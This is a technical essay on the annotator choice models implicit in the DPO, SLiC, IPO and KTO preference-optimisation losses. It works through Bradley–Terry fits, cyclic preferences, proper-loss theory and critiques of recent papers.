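# The choice models behind the SLiC, IPO and KTO preference losses

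## From an annotator's choice to a training loss

Preference training adjusts a language model to people's judgements about which answers are better. It usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to the judgements. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which replaces both stages by minimising a single loss, a quantity computed from the language model's own probabilities.

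DPO's loss is derived from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. Other losses serve the same purpose but are not derived from this model. The best known are the hinge loss of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), the squared loss of IPO (identity preference optimization) and the value function of KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization). These losses still make assumptions about how annotators choose, but the assumptions are harder to see. When those assumptions are false, the trained model can favour answers that most annotators would have rejected.

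### Preference records

A preference record holds a prompt, two answers to it and a note of which answer the annotator preferred. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a library for this kind of training, gives an example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". The record has no field for how strong the preference was or the reason for it. An annotator who found one summary slightly smoother than another leaves the same kind of record as one who rejected a summary for a false statement.

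Some datasets have a simpler format, in which each record holds one answer and one label, such as ("blue", True). A thumbs-up button produces records like this. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that such approval labels are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, which is a large part of the reason to want a loss that can use them.

People disagree, and the same person can waver, so we model their comparisons with p(a ≻ b), the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, attribute the randomness to which person is asked. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, add that each annotator may also answer inconsistently, especially when the two answers are close in value. A dataset that records only the winner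 doesn't distinguish these two sources of randomness. An 80% preference for a could mean that four in five annotators always choose a, or that every annotator chooses a 80% of the time.

Somebody also has to pick which answers annotators see. Theoretical work usually assumes that both answers are drawn independently from one distribution, called the comparison distribution. In practice the answers often come from models other than the one being trained. For example, *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used 64,000 human judgements on summaries that several models had written of Reddit posts.

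### Scores, gaps and choice models

In this literature a language model is a *policy*, written π: for each prompt, a probability distribution over answers. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model as it stood before preference training, usually the fine-tuned one. The *score* of an answer y compares the two on a log scale (the prompt stays fixed throughout, so the formulas leave it out):

z(y) = log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

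Every score is zero when training begins. If training doubles the probability of an answer, its score rises to log 2, about 0.69. For a record in which the annotator chose a over b, the *score gap* is s = z(a) − z(b).

The gap can grow even when both answers become less likely. If the chosen answer loses half its probability and the rejected one loses seven eighths, the gap is log 4, or 1.39. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, where they warn against treating the accuracy of a policy's implied preferences as a measure of the quality of its answers.

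A *choice model* is a rule that gives the probability of each choice. When the rule depends only on a gap between two numbers, the function from gap to probability is its *response curve*. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve:

p(a ≻ b) = σ(gap), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The inverse of the curve turns a probability p into its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). An 80% preference therefore means a gap of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 = 1.39, and a 99% preference means a gap of 4.60. No finite gap gives 100%.

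According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo first documented the Bradley-Terry model in 1928, for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, which implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Replacing the model's logistic curve with the normal distribution's curve gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well.

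More fundamentally, both models assume that each option has a fixed worth which drives the choice. Truong, in *Human Preference Models*, lists the standard objections: people's choices shift with how a question is framed, and people make many choices intuitively, without maximising anything. His partial rebuttal is that one can always add more context to the model. That helps with framing effects only if someone recorded the context, and a chosen/rejected pair does not include it.

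### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF already used. Suppose each answer has a reward r(y), a number for how good people find it. RLHF looks for the policy that earns high reward without drifting far from the reference policy, and measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is simply the average score of the answers that the trained policy produces. So the objective is

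maximise the average of r(y) − β z(y), over answers y drawn from π

The constant β is the price of drift.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The best policy, π_opt, multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(r(y)/β), then divides by Z, the sum of these products over every possible answer, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective shows that the objective, divided by β, equals log Z minus the KL divergence between π and π_opt. Since log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, the objective is highest when π equals π_opt.

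Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because there are far too many possible answers. It drops out, however, as soon as one compares two answers to the same prompt. Taking logs gives r(y) = β z(y) + β log Z, with the same Z for every answer, and subtraction removes it:

r(a) − r(b) = β s

A difference in reward is now a difference in the policy's own log-probabilities, and the separate reward model has become unnecessary.

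Only at this point do annotators come in. If they choose by Bradley–Terry with these rewards, the probability of seeing a chosen over b is σ(βs). Fitting the policy by maximum likelihood means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average over all records of

DPO loss = −log σ(βs)

If 80% of annotators prefer a to b, a larger gap s lowers the loss on four records in five and raises it on the rest. The average loss is lowest where σ(βs) = 0.8, which gives βs = 1.39. With β = 1, training should make the ratio of a's probability to b's four times what it was in the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the gap has to reach 13.9, and the ratio has to grow by a factor of 4 to the tenth power, a little over a million. The probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of small factors, so this change is less extreme than it sounds.

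The target is always relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy made b ten times as probable as a, then quadrupling the ratio of a's probability to b's (β = 1 again) still leaves b two and a half times as probable. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO has a hidden assumption that the best RLHF policy already favours the preferred answer, and that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if this holds. That seems too strong. No line of the derivation needs the assumption, and RLHF with the same reward and the same β also ends with b ahead. Yang and colleagues grant this second point, and call RLHF's result the optimal trade-off between reward and drift. The practical worry is still fair, since the DPO loss can fall while the model keeps producing the answer people rejected.

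Only the last of the four steps concerns human choice. Azar and colleagues make this separation precise by showing that, if a best-fitting set of finite rewards exists, DPO and RLHF share the same optimal policy whether or not real preferences follow Bradley–Terry. The last step is therefore the natural one to change. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces DPO's −log σ(βs) with any convex function of βs that slopes downwards at zero. The slope condition ensures that training at least starts by moving the gap in the annotator's direction.

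### The other losses in the same notation

| Loss | Formula | Data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βs) | pairs |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, δ − s) | pairs |
| IPO (squared) | (s − 1/(2τ))² | pairs |
| KTO, desirable answer | λ_D × [1 − σ(β(z(y) − z₀))] | single labels |
| KTO, undesirable answer | λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − z(y)))] | single labels |

The hinge loss is zero once the gap reaches the margin δ. In the original SLiC, the score is the answer's log-probability, without a reference policy. Zhao and colleagues instead keep the model near its starting point by adding a term that rewards high probability on a target answer, and they set the margin to 1.0. Tang and colleagues omit this term and add the reference policy to the hinge loss to make it comparable with DPO and IPO.

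IPO's squared loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1/(2τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, as β does in DPO. Equivalent settings can differ by a factor of two across papers because the notation varies. Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as (βs − 1)², which is lowest at a gap of s = 1/β, so their β is twice the τ of Azar and colleagues.

KTO compares the score of a single answer with a reference point z₀, rather than with the score of a second answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues define z₀ as the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy, and estimate it roughly from other examples in the same training batch. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count. KTO can also run on comparison data once the pairs are split into separate examples. Hugging Face's trainer does this automatically,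 labelling every chosen answer True and every rejected answer False. Ethayarajh and colleagues did the same in their experiments and called it "a naive assumption". It loses information, because the better of two bad answers is labelled as good.

Of these formulas, only DPO's includes a response curve, because its σ is the choice model itself. The σ in KTO's formula gives the shape of a value function. For the other losses, deriving a model of the annotator from the formula takes an extra argument, and the same loss may imply more than one choice model.

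### Four answers that Bradley–Terry cannot fit

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on an invented set of preferences among four answers, which is also a convenient test case for the other losses. Each entry is the probability that the answer on the left beats the one at the top.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y1** | .50 | .99 | .25 | .25 |
| **y2** | .01 | .50 | .75 | .25 |
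| **y3** | .75 | .25 | .50 | .25 |
| **y4** | .75 | .75 | .75 | .50 |

y4 is clearly the best answer, since annotators prefer it to each of the others with probability 75%. But they also prefer y1 to y2 (99%), y2 to y3 (75%) and y3 to y1 (75%). These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking of these three answers agrees with all three majorities.

Disagreement between annotators cannot by itself produce a cycle this strong. A person with a fixed ranking of y1, y2 and y3 can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so in a population of such people the three probabilities could add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.49, so at least some of these imaginary annotators must have cyclic preferences themselves, or judge different pairs by different standards.

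Bradley–Terry cannot represent the cycle. It treats the log-odds of each preference as a difference between two scores. Round any triangle of answers, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the log-odds must sum to zero. Wills and colleagues also prove the converse, that Bradley–Terry holds exactly if the log-odds sum to zero round every triangle (apart from triangles that never come up). In the table, the log-odds from y1 to y2, y2 to y3 and y3 back to y1 are 4.60, 1.10 and 1.10, which sum to about 6.8. DPO is therefore *misspecified* here, meaning that no setting of its scores reproduces how the annotators choose. A larger network does not help, because the log-odds would still be score differences.

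One can still ask for the best available fit. With all six pairs equally common, maximum likelihood gives rewards of −0.02 for y1, −0.54 for y2, −0.28 for y3 and 0.83 for y4. Only the differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. The probabilities that these rewards imply are some way off:

| Choice | Annotators | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 99% | 63% |
| y2 over y3 | 75% | 43% |
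| y3 over y1 | 75% | 44% |
| y4 over y1 | 75% | 70% |
| y4 over y2 | 75% | 80% |
| y4 over y3 | 75% | 75% |

The fit has the wrong favourite in two pairs out of six, and it turns a near-unanimous preference into a mild one.

At the optimum, the model does match each answer's total, meaning that the predicted wins for an answer add up to its observed wins. For y1 the observed total is .99 + .25 + .25 = 1.49, and the fitted total is .63 + .56 + .30, also 1.49. The totals are a sufficient statistic, so the fitted scores depend on the table only through them. Subtracting 0.40 from each link of the cycle leaves y1 over y2 at 59%, y2 over y3 at 35% and y3 over y1 at 35%. This changes neither the totals nor the scores, but it removes the cycle, and the majority preferences now give the order y1, y3, y2. With equally common pairs and a flexible enough policy, DPO would train the same model on either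 table.

Dividing an answer's total by the number of comparisons gives its *average win rate*, the probability that it beats an answer drawn from the comparison distribution. This is closely related to the Borda score in voting theory. If the four answers are equally likely and an answer counts as beating itself half the time, the average win rates are .50 for y1, .38 for y2, .44 for y3 and .69 for y4. They rank the answers in the same order as the Bradley–Terry scores. A proof in *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, shows that the two orders always agree when every pair is compared equally often. Procaccia and colleagues show that when the fit includes a penalty on large scores, as it often does for reward models, the observed and predicted totals no longer have to match. Each answer's observed average win rate instead equals the predicted one plus the penalty weight times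 its score.

An answer's average win rate depends on its competition as well as on the answer itself. Suppose the pool holds five copies of y2 instead of one, and each copy beats another half the time. The annotators' preferences are unchanged, but y1 now has five opponents that it beats 99% of the time. Its average win rate rises to .74, above y4's .72, and a Bradley–Terry fit to the enlarged pool ranks y1 first. Procaccia and colleagues worry about this because near-duplicates are common when language models write the answers.

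In the original experiment, Azar and colleagues report that with τ = 0.1 DPO picked y1 as the best answer while IPO picked y4, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% entry. The fit above does not support that explanation. With all pairs equally common, y4 leads y1 by 0.85, and because their reference policy was uniform, changing τ changes the size of that lead but does not reverse it. Their DPO result probably reflects which pairs the experiment happened to draw, or where the optimiser stopped.

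## Three ways to read a choice model out of a loss

The loss on one record is f(s), where s is the score gap in favour of the answer the annotator chose. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the loss would be f(−s). For DPO, f(s) = −log σ(βs), so the response curve σ(βs) appears explicitly in the loss. For other losses, one has to infer the curve from f, and there are three ways to try.

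The *likelihood test* checks whether the loss is minus the logarithm of a choice probability. The *best-fit test* finds the gap that minimizes the average loss, given how many annotators prefer each answer. The *utility test* checks whether the loss is a theory of how much people value an answer rather than how they choose. The same loss can pass one of these tests and fail another. β is 1 throughout to keep the formulas short.

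### The likelihood test

If a loss f is a negative log-likelihood, exp(−f(s)) and exp(−f(−s)) are the probabilities of the two possible choices, so they must sum to one at every gap s. A constant sum other than one is also acceptable, because adding a constant to the loss rescales the sum without affecting training. Multiplying the loss by a positive number doesn't move its minimum either, so the test is whether some positive multiple of the loss gives a constant sum.

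The logistic loss passes, since σ(s) + σ(−s) = 1. So does the loss derived in the same way from the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve. The exponential loss, f(s) = e^(−s), comes from the AdaBoost classification algorithm, and Tang and colleagues list it among the losses that nobody had yet turned into a preference method. It fails, since the two numbers sum to 0.74 at a gap of 0 and 0.87 at a gap of 2. Multiplying the loss by log 2 brings the sum to one at a gap of 0 and at very large gaps, but the sum is 0.93 at a gap of 1.

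*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) omits this check. It defines a "surrogate-induced preference model" for any convex loss by setting the choice probability to exp(−f(s)), then argues that if annotators follow this model, minimising the loss gives the same policy as RLHF with their true rewards. For the exponential loss, the two choice probabilities sum to less than 1, so annotators can follow the model only if some of them decline to choose. If the dataset leaves out those who decline, the equivalence fails. At a true gap of 1, 69% choose the better answer, 7% choose the worse one and 24% decline. The better answer then gets 91% of the recorded choices, and the exponential loss is lowest at a gap of 1.18. At a true gap of 2, it is lowest at 3.63. The theorem therefore needs the extra assumption that the two probabilities sum to 1.

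Whether a loss corresponds to a likelihood also depends on what annotators can report. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models in which the annotator gives a number c for how much better one answer is. In one of these models, c follows a normal distribution centred on the score gap s, and the negative log-likelihood is (s − c)²/2 plus a term that doesn't involve s. A squared loss therefore corresponds to a valid likelihood for graded comparisons. Ordinary preference records have no grades. Setting c = 1 for every record gives IPO's formula up to scale, but annotators with normally distributed grades would be very unlikely to all report exactly 1.

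### The best-fit test

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers a to b. At a gap of s, the average loss is

p f(s) + (1 − p) f(−s)

If training can set this gap freely, it will move to wherever the average is lowest. For a smooth loss, that is where the slope is zero:

p f′(s) − (1 − p) f′(−s) = 0

Solving for p gives

p = f′(−s) / (f′(s) + f′(−s))

The right-hand side is a response curve. For each gap, it gives the share of annotators for whom that gap is the best fit.

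As expected, the logistic loss gives the logistic curve. Its slope is −σ(−s) at s and −σ(s) at −s. These add up to −1, so p = σ(s). The exponential loss has slopes −e^(−s) and −e^s, which give p = e^s / (e^s + e^(−s)) = σ(2s). This is the Bradley–Terry curve made twice as steep, even though the exponential loss is not the likelihood of any choice model. With 80% of annotators in favour, the exponential loss is lowest at a gap of 0.69 and the logistic loss at 1.39.

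The formula appears in Reid and Williamson (2009), *Composite Binary Losses*, where it is part of a theory of *proper losses*. Imagine a forecaster who states a probability q that a will win. The forecaster pays ℓ₁(q) if a wins and ℓ₀(q) if b wins. The loss is proper if stating the true probability minimises the expected payment, and strictly proper if every other statement costs more. The log loss, −log q and −log(1 − q), is strictly proper. So is the squared loss, (1 − q)² and q². The absolute error, 1 − q and q, isn't proper at all. If 80% of annotators prefer a, the expected payment is 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q, so the forecaster does best by claiming 100%. (KTO's formula has this shape when its two weights are equal.)

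The two halves of a proper loss are not independent. When both are differentiable, properness requires

−ℓ₁′(q) / (1 − q) = ℓ₀′(q) / q

at every q, so anyone who has chosen one half has also chosen the other, up to a constant. This is an old result that Reid and Williamson trace to Shuford and colleagues. What they add is a rule for losses on gaps. Suppose we want to use a curve F to turn gaps into probabilities, and want the loss to be proper for those probabilities, so that f(s) = ℓ₁(F(s)) and f(−s) = ℓ₀(F(s)). For a differentiable loss this works if and only if F is the best-fit curve. Any other curve, in their word, is "inconsistent". They allow one exception in a footnote: where the loss is flat, more than one curve may do. The hinge loss is flat over half the line.

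Any loss that passes the likelihood test also has a best-fit curve, and both tests give the same curve because the log loss is proper. The converse is false, since the exponential loss has a best-fit curve but fails the likelihood test. The tests can disagree because the likelihood test uses the values of the loss at s and −s, while the best-fit test uses only its slopes there. The likelihood test is about where a loss came from, and a loss can fail it and still train a sensible model. The best-fit test is more useful for working out what a trained model has learned about its annotators.

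### The utility test

Economists distinguish an outcome's utility, which is how much a person values it, from the rule that turns utilities into choices. Suppose somebody values answer a at 2 and answer b at 1. Depending on the rule, they might choose a every time, 73% of the time (Bradley–Terry), or 84% of the time (the normal curve). A loss built from a utility function therefore implies no choice probabilities until somebody adds a rule.

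KTO, for example, takes the shape of its value function from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. It trains the model to produce answers that a reader would value highly, but no step of the derivation gives the probability that the reader will press the thumbs-up button.

This test requires the derivation of the loss as well as its formula, because an engineer who wanted a smooth, bounded stand-in for the number of misclassified answers might write down the same expression without considering utility. The best-fit test still applies to a loss that began as a utility, since training on real labels settles at a minimum whatever the designer intended.

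### Gaps between answers have to add up

A response curve can't be tested on a single pair of answers. If 70% of annotators prefer a to b, nearly any curve gives 70% at some gap between them. A third answer makes the curve testable, because the gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. Suppose 70% prefer a to b and 70% prefer b to c. The logistic curve then predicts that 84% will prefer a to c, the normal curve predicts 85%, and a straight line predicts 90%.

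The best-fit formula treats each gap as free, and with three or more answers the gaps aren't free. If the preferences do not fit the loss's curve, training has to compromise between pairs, and here two losses with the same curve can part ways. Suppose that all pairs are equally common and the annotators choose as in the second column:

| Choice | Annotators | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|---|
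| b over a | 62% | 52% | 47% |
| a over c | 99% | 89% | 90% |
| b over c | 80% | 90% | 89% |

These annotators' preferences contain no cycle, and a population of people with fixed rankings could produce them (61% with the order b, a, c; 20% with a, c, b; 18% with a, b, c; and 1% with b, c, a). But Bradley–Terry cannot fit them, because the log-odds of b over a and of a over c don't sum to the log-odds of b over c.

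The two fits in the table are nearly the same, except in which response they rank first. The logistic loss ranks b first. The exponential loss ranks a first, although 62% of annotators prefer b to a. This happens because one annotator in five prefers c to b. The exponential loss penalises a large gap in the wrong direction so heavily that these annotators' choices pull b's score down, and almost nobody's choices do the same to a. So the best-fit curve fully describes what a loss does only when the annotators follow that curve.

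Mohri and Zhong measure the size of the problem with the *minimizability gap*, the difference between the lowest average loss that a class of models can reach and the average of the lowest losses possible on each pair separately. They show that the gap is zero for the logistic loss if annotators follow Bradley–Terry and the class contains the true reward function. In the table above, the gap is about 0.05 per record, even for a model that can give the three answers any scores.

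### Does the choice model vanish?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a much more liberal conclusion than Reid and Williamson do. In *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*, they ask how far they can generalise DPO without losing its theoretical backing. A later version appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *DPO Unchained*. According to its abstract, any loss that meets the paper's conditions can be combined with "any human choice model". If so, the choice model "vanishes" from the design of the loss, and there would be little point in asking what SLiC or IPO assumes about annotators.

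The paper splits DPO into three choices: the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the choice model and the loss. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the penalty is a proper loss with a separate term for each answer, and there are more than two answers, it must be the logarithmic loss, which gives KL divergence. With most other penalties, an answer's reward also depends on the probabilities of all the other answers. This is a good reason to keep the log-ratio score, as all the losses discussed here that use a reference policy do.

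Their treatment of choice starts from axioms, which they adapt from a textbook by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. Annotators may abstain, so p(a ≻ b) and p(b ≻ a) can sum to less than one. They may also face lotteries, such as "answer a with probability α, otherwise answer b", and their choice probabilities for a lottery are the corresponding averages. "Preferred" means chosen with probability at least one half. The axioms are as follows:

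- Nobody abstains when both options are the same.
- If annotators compare x with y and x with z without abstaining, and x is preferred both times or neither time, then they don't abstain between y and z.
- If x is preferred to y, some chain of comparisons leads from x to y in which nobody abstains and each option is preferred to the next.
- Strengths of preference combine consistently. If x beats y at least as often as x′ beats y′, and y beats z at least as often as y′ beats z′, then x beats z at least as often as x′ beats z′. (This one, called monotonicity, also requires that nobody abstains between x′ and z′, given that nobody abstains in the comparisons leading up to it.)

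The textbook proof relies on an axiom that every probability between two choice probabilities is produced by some option. This is hard to defend for a finite list of answers. Lotteries solve the problem because mixing two answers in the right proportion gives any intermediate probability.

From these axioms, the paper's Theorem 4.2 derives a utility u for each answer and a strictly increasing function F such that

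p(a ≻ b) = F(u(a) − u(b)), with F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1

If nobody abstains, the sum is one. The economist Gérard Debreu studied this setting in 1958, and Bradley–Terry is the special case in which F is logistic.

The theorem does not determine F, but the axioms still rule out some preferences, including those of the annotators in the table above. Since b beats a more often than a beats itself, monotonicity requires b to beat c at least as often as a does. But a beats c 99% of the time, and b beats c only 80% of the time. The axioms also rule out the cycle among the four answers that Bradley–Terry could not fit.

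The treatment of abstention is also odd. Two copies of the same answer must each win half the time, so F(0) = ½. Because F is strictly increasing, any answer with a higher utility than its rival must win votes from more than half of all annotators, including those who abstain. But if two answers are nearly equally good, 40% of annotators might abstain, while 31% choose one answer and 29% choose the other. No F and u can produce this split, although it looks like ordinary behaviour.

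The claim about vanishing rests on Theorem 4.3. Take any strictly increasing function ψ for the loss and any strictly increasing F for the annotators. Then there is a strictly proper loss such that

ψ(z) = ℓ₀(F(z))

Training applies ψ to the gap measured from the losing answer's side, −s, so f(s) = ψ(−s) = ℓ₀(F(−s)). The loss on a record is therefore the penalty for giving the losing answer a probability of F(−s). The constructive proof in the appendix defines ℓ₀ as ψ applied to the inverse of F, then derives the matching ℓ₁ that properness requires.

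The mathematics is fine, but ℓ₁ plays no part in training. The training loss applies ℓ₀ to the loser of each record, whichever answer that was. Let q = F(s) be the stated probability that a beats b, and suppose nobody abstains. Training then minimises

p ℓ₀(1 − q) + (1 − p) ℓ₀(q)

while properness is a guarantee about

p ℓ₁(q) + (1 − p) ℓ₀(q)

These are the same only if the loss is *symmetric*, meaning that ℓ₁(q) = ℓ₀(1 − q) up to a constant. By Reid and Williamson's result, the loss that the theorem constructs is symmetric for only one choice of F, the best-fit curve.

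An example shows what happens otherwise. Pair the exponential loss with the ordinary logistic curve, F(z) = σ(z), instead of its best-fit curve σ(2z). The construction gives ℓ₀(q) = q/(1 − q) and ℓ₁(q) = log((1 − q)/q), and the pair is strictly proper, as promised. Now let 80% of annotators prefer a. With both halves in use, the expected loss is lowest at q = 0.8. Actual training minimises

0.8 × (1 − q)/q + 0.2 × q/(1 − q)

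which is lowest at q = 2/3. The gap comes out as 0.69, and the assumed curve reads that as a 67% preference. A 99% preference comes out as 91%.

Getting σ(s), the curve that the theorem seems to offer, requires changing the exponential loss. Using both halves and treating the two answers alike turns the loss into (e^(−s) − s)/2, whose best-fit curve is σ(s).

The theorem shows that for any acceptable pair of loss and choice model there is some proper loss, half of which matches. It doesn't show that minimising the loss recovers the annotators' probabilities, which is what matters for training. In what Zhou and colleagues call the canonical case, F comes from the loss itself, and they note that when annotators never abstain, their simplified formula requires a symmetric loss. There the paper's F and the best-fit curve agree. The problem arises only in the more general "composite" case, which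 is the source of the claim that losses and choice models can be paired freely.

Abstention does buy some real freedom. If the dataset leaves out the people who abstained, the share p that training sees is F(s)/(F(s) + F(−s)), and the best-fit condition becomes

F(s) / F(−s) = f′(−s) / f′(s)

This determines the odds among those who answer, but the number of people who abstain at each gap size can still vary within the limits the axioms set.

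A mismatched curve does little harm in the example above. If annotators follow Bradley–Terry, the exponential loss halves every gap, which has the same effect as a stronger penalty on drift. A curve with a different shape does more harm. If annotators follow the normal curve, the logistic loss pairs utility gaps of 1 and 2 with score gaps of 1.67 and 3.76. The second score gap isn't twice the first, so no set of scores can match all three pairwise gaps between three evenly spaced answers.

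The theorem also applies less to SLiC, IPO and KTO than its generality suggests. It requires a loss that falls strictly as the gap grows. This excludes IPO, whose squared loss rises again beyond its target, and Zhou and colleagues say that the theorem does not cover non-monotonic losses. SLiC's hinge loss stops falling at the margin δ. The constructed ℓ₀ would then give a forecaster the same loss for stating any probability below F(−δ), so it cannot be strictly proper. KTO is outside the theorem because its labels are not choices between two answers.

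A hinge with zero margin can still be reached as a limit of losses that do qualify. The paper gives the example of the Matushita loss, (√(μ² + s²) − s)/2, which approaches this hinge as μ shrinks to zero. Its response curve, ½(1 + s/√(s² + μ²)), approaches a step from 0 to 1. The limit is an extreme choice model in which every annotator always chooses the better answer.

The paper's one experiment isn't relevant to any of this. The paper trains Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with a non-convex variant of the exponential loss, at three settings, and reports from two runs that giving up convexity can help.

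### Preference losses as classifiers

Tang and colleagues avoid the question of choice models by treating each preference record as an ordinary classification example, in which the input is a pair of answers and the label is which one won. The aim is to minimise the number of wrong predictions. That number is hard to optimise because the error on each pair jumps from 0 to 1 at a gap of zero, so they replace it with a convex function such as the logistic, hinge or squared loss. This requires no probability model of the annotator, and Tang and colleagues say that they make no assumption about the structure of preferences.

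They also explain the score difference, which might look like a leftover from Bradley–Terry. RLHF maximises a reward, so each answer needs a single number, and subtraction is the natural way to compare two numbers. They admit that this assumes a single ranking of all the answers, and say that in general one should train a model that takes both answers at once and can represent cyclic preferences.

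*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) goes further in the same direction. It aims for "order consistency", which means getting the order of each pair right. As an alternative to Bradley–Terry, it proposes a classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won, with the classifier's log-odds as the reward. This removes the subtraction but keeps the probabilities, because a classifier trained on single answers with the log loss estimates each answer's average win rate, which depends on the pool of competitors.

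A theorem known as Bayes consistency supports the classification view. If f is convex and differentiable and has a negative slope at zero, minimising the loss gives a prediction with the same sign as the majority preference. But the proof requires a separate, free prediction for every pair, and Tang and colleagues only conjecture that some of this carries over to models that score one answer at a time. The three answers above are a counterexample, because the exponential loss meets all the conditions on f but still ranks a above b when 62% prefer b.

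Mohri and Zhong raise another objection to the guarantee. Suppose every model in the class gives almost the same score to both answers in some pair, perhaps two near-synonyms. A model that scores them equally then has nearly the lowest possible loss on that pair, but it may still have the order wrong. Mohri and Zhong conclude that a low loss guarantees nothing about ranking errors unless training also enforces a margin. This is correct in the worst case, but it seems to matter little in practice, because the argument puts all the data on one pair that the models score almost equally, and mixing up two near-synonyms does little damage.

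The more basic difficulty is that preference training builds the size of the predicted gap into the policy, whereas classification requires only its sign. For a single pair, the DPO loss with β = 1 is lowest when training has raised the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by 4% for a 51% preference and multiplied it by 99 for a 99% preference. With the exponential loss, the figures are 2% and a factor of about 10. All four results have the right sign, so the two losses are equally good for classification. Tang and colleagues themselves note that the predictions "can differ drastically depending on f".

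## SLiC's hinge loss: only the majority's direction counts

Of the three losses, SLiC's is the closest to plain classification. It penalises a record until the chosen answer leads by a fixed margin δ, after which the record has no effect. This hinge loss was already familiar from the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the boundary between two classes with the most room on either side. Statisticians had long asked what probability model, if any, the hinge loss corresponds to, and their answers apply to annotators with little change.

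### The original loss and the later one

SLiC began without human judgements. Its first version ranked a model's outputs by their similarity to a human-written text. SLiC-HF takes the ranking from people instead. If an annotator chose a over b, the full loss is

max(0, δ − log π(a) + log π(b)) − λ log π(t)

The first term is the hinge. With δ = 1, it reaches zero once a is about 2.7 times as probable as b. The second term, weighted by λ, is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary fine-tuning on a target answer t. The target is either the human-written summary from the fine-tuning data or the best of several summaries generated by the model. Zhao and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy term serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in RLHF but doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory.

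Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, replaced the raw log-probabilities with log-ratios to the reference policy, which turns the hinge into max(0, δ − s). They also dropped the cross-entropy term because it had not significantly improved their results. Tang and colleagues analyse this later version, and Hugging Face's library implements it. Papers call both versions SLiC, although the score is defined differently in each. The mathematics of a single gap is the same for both if, in the original version, s stands for the difference in raw log-probabilities.

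### One pair of answers

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers a to b, and training can set the gap s freely. For gaps between −δ and δ, the average loss is

p(δ − s) + (1 − p)(δ + s) = δ − (2p − 1)s

This is a straight line. If p is above one half, the line falls until s reaches δ. Beyond that point, the loss is zero on the majority's records but keeps growing on the minority's, so the average loss rises. The minimum is therefore at δ, whatever the size of the majority. If most annotators prefer b, the minimum is at −δ.

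With δ = 1 for the hinge and β = 1 for DPO, the best gaps are:

| Annotators who prefer a | DPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | −0.04 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1 |
| 100% | no finite gap | anything from 1 upwards |

In *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) wrote that minimising the hinge loss in SVMs "cannot correspond to fitting a probability model", because different probabilities can give the same result. The trained gap therefore doesn't show how large a majority was.

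One advantage of this is that random annotator mistakes do not move the target unless they change the majority. But the jump at 50% makes the target unstable when preferences are nearly even. If 51% of a large population prefers a, a random sample of 100 people will contain a majority for b about 38% of the time. The hinge loss's target is then −1 instead of 1, whereas DPO's target moves only slightly.

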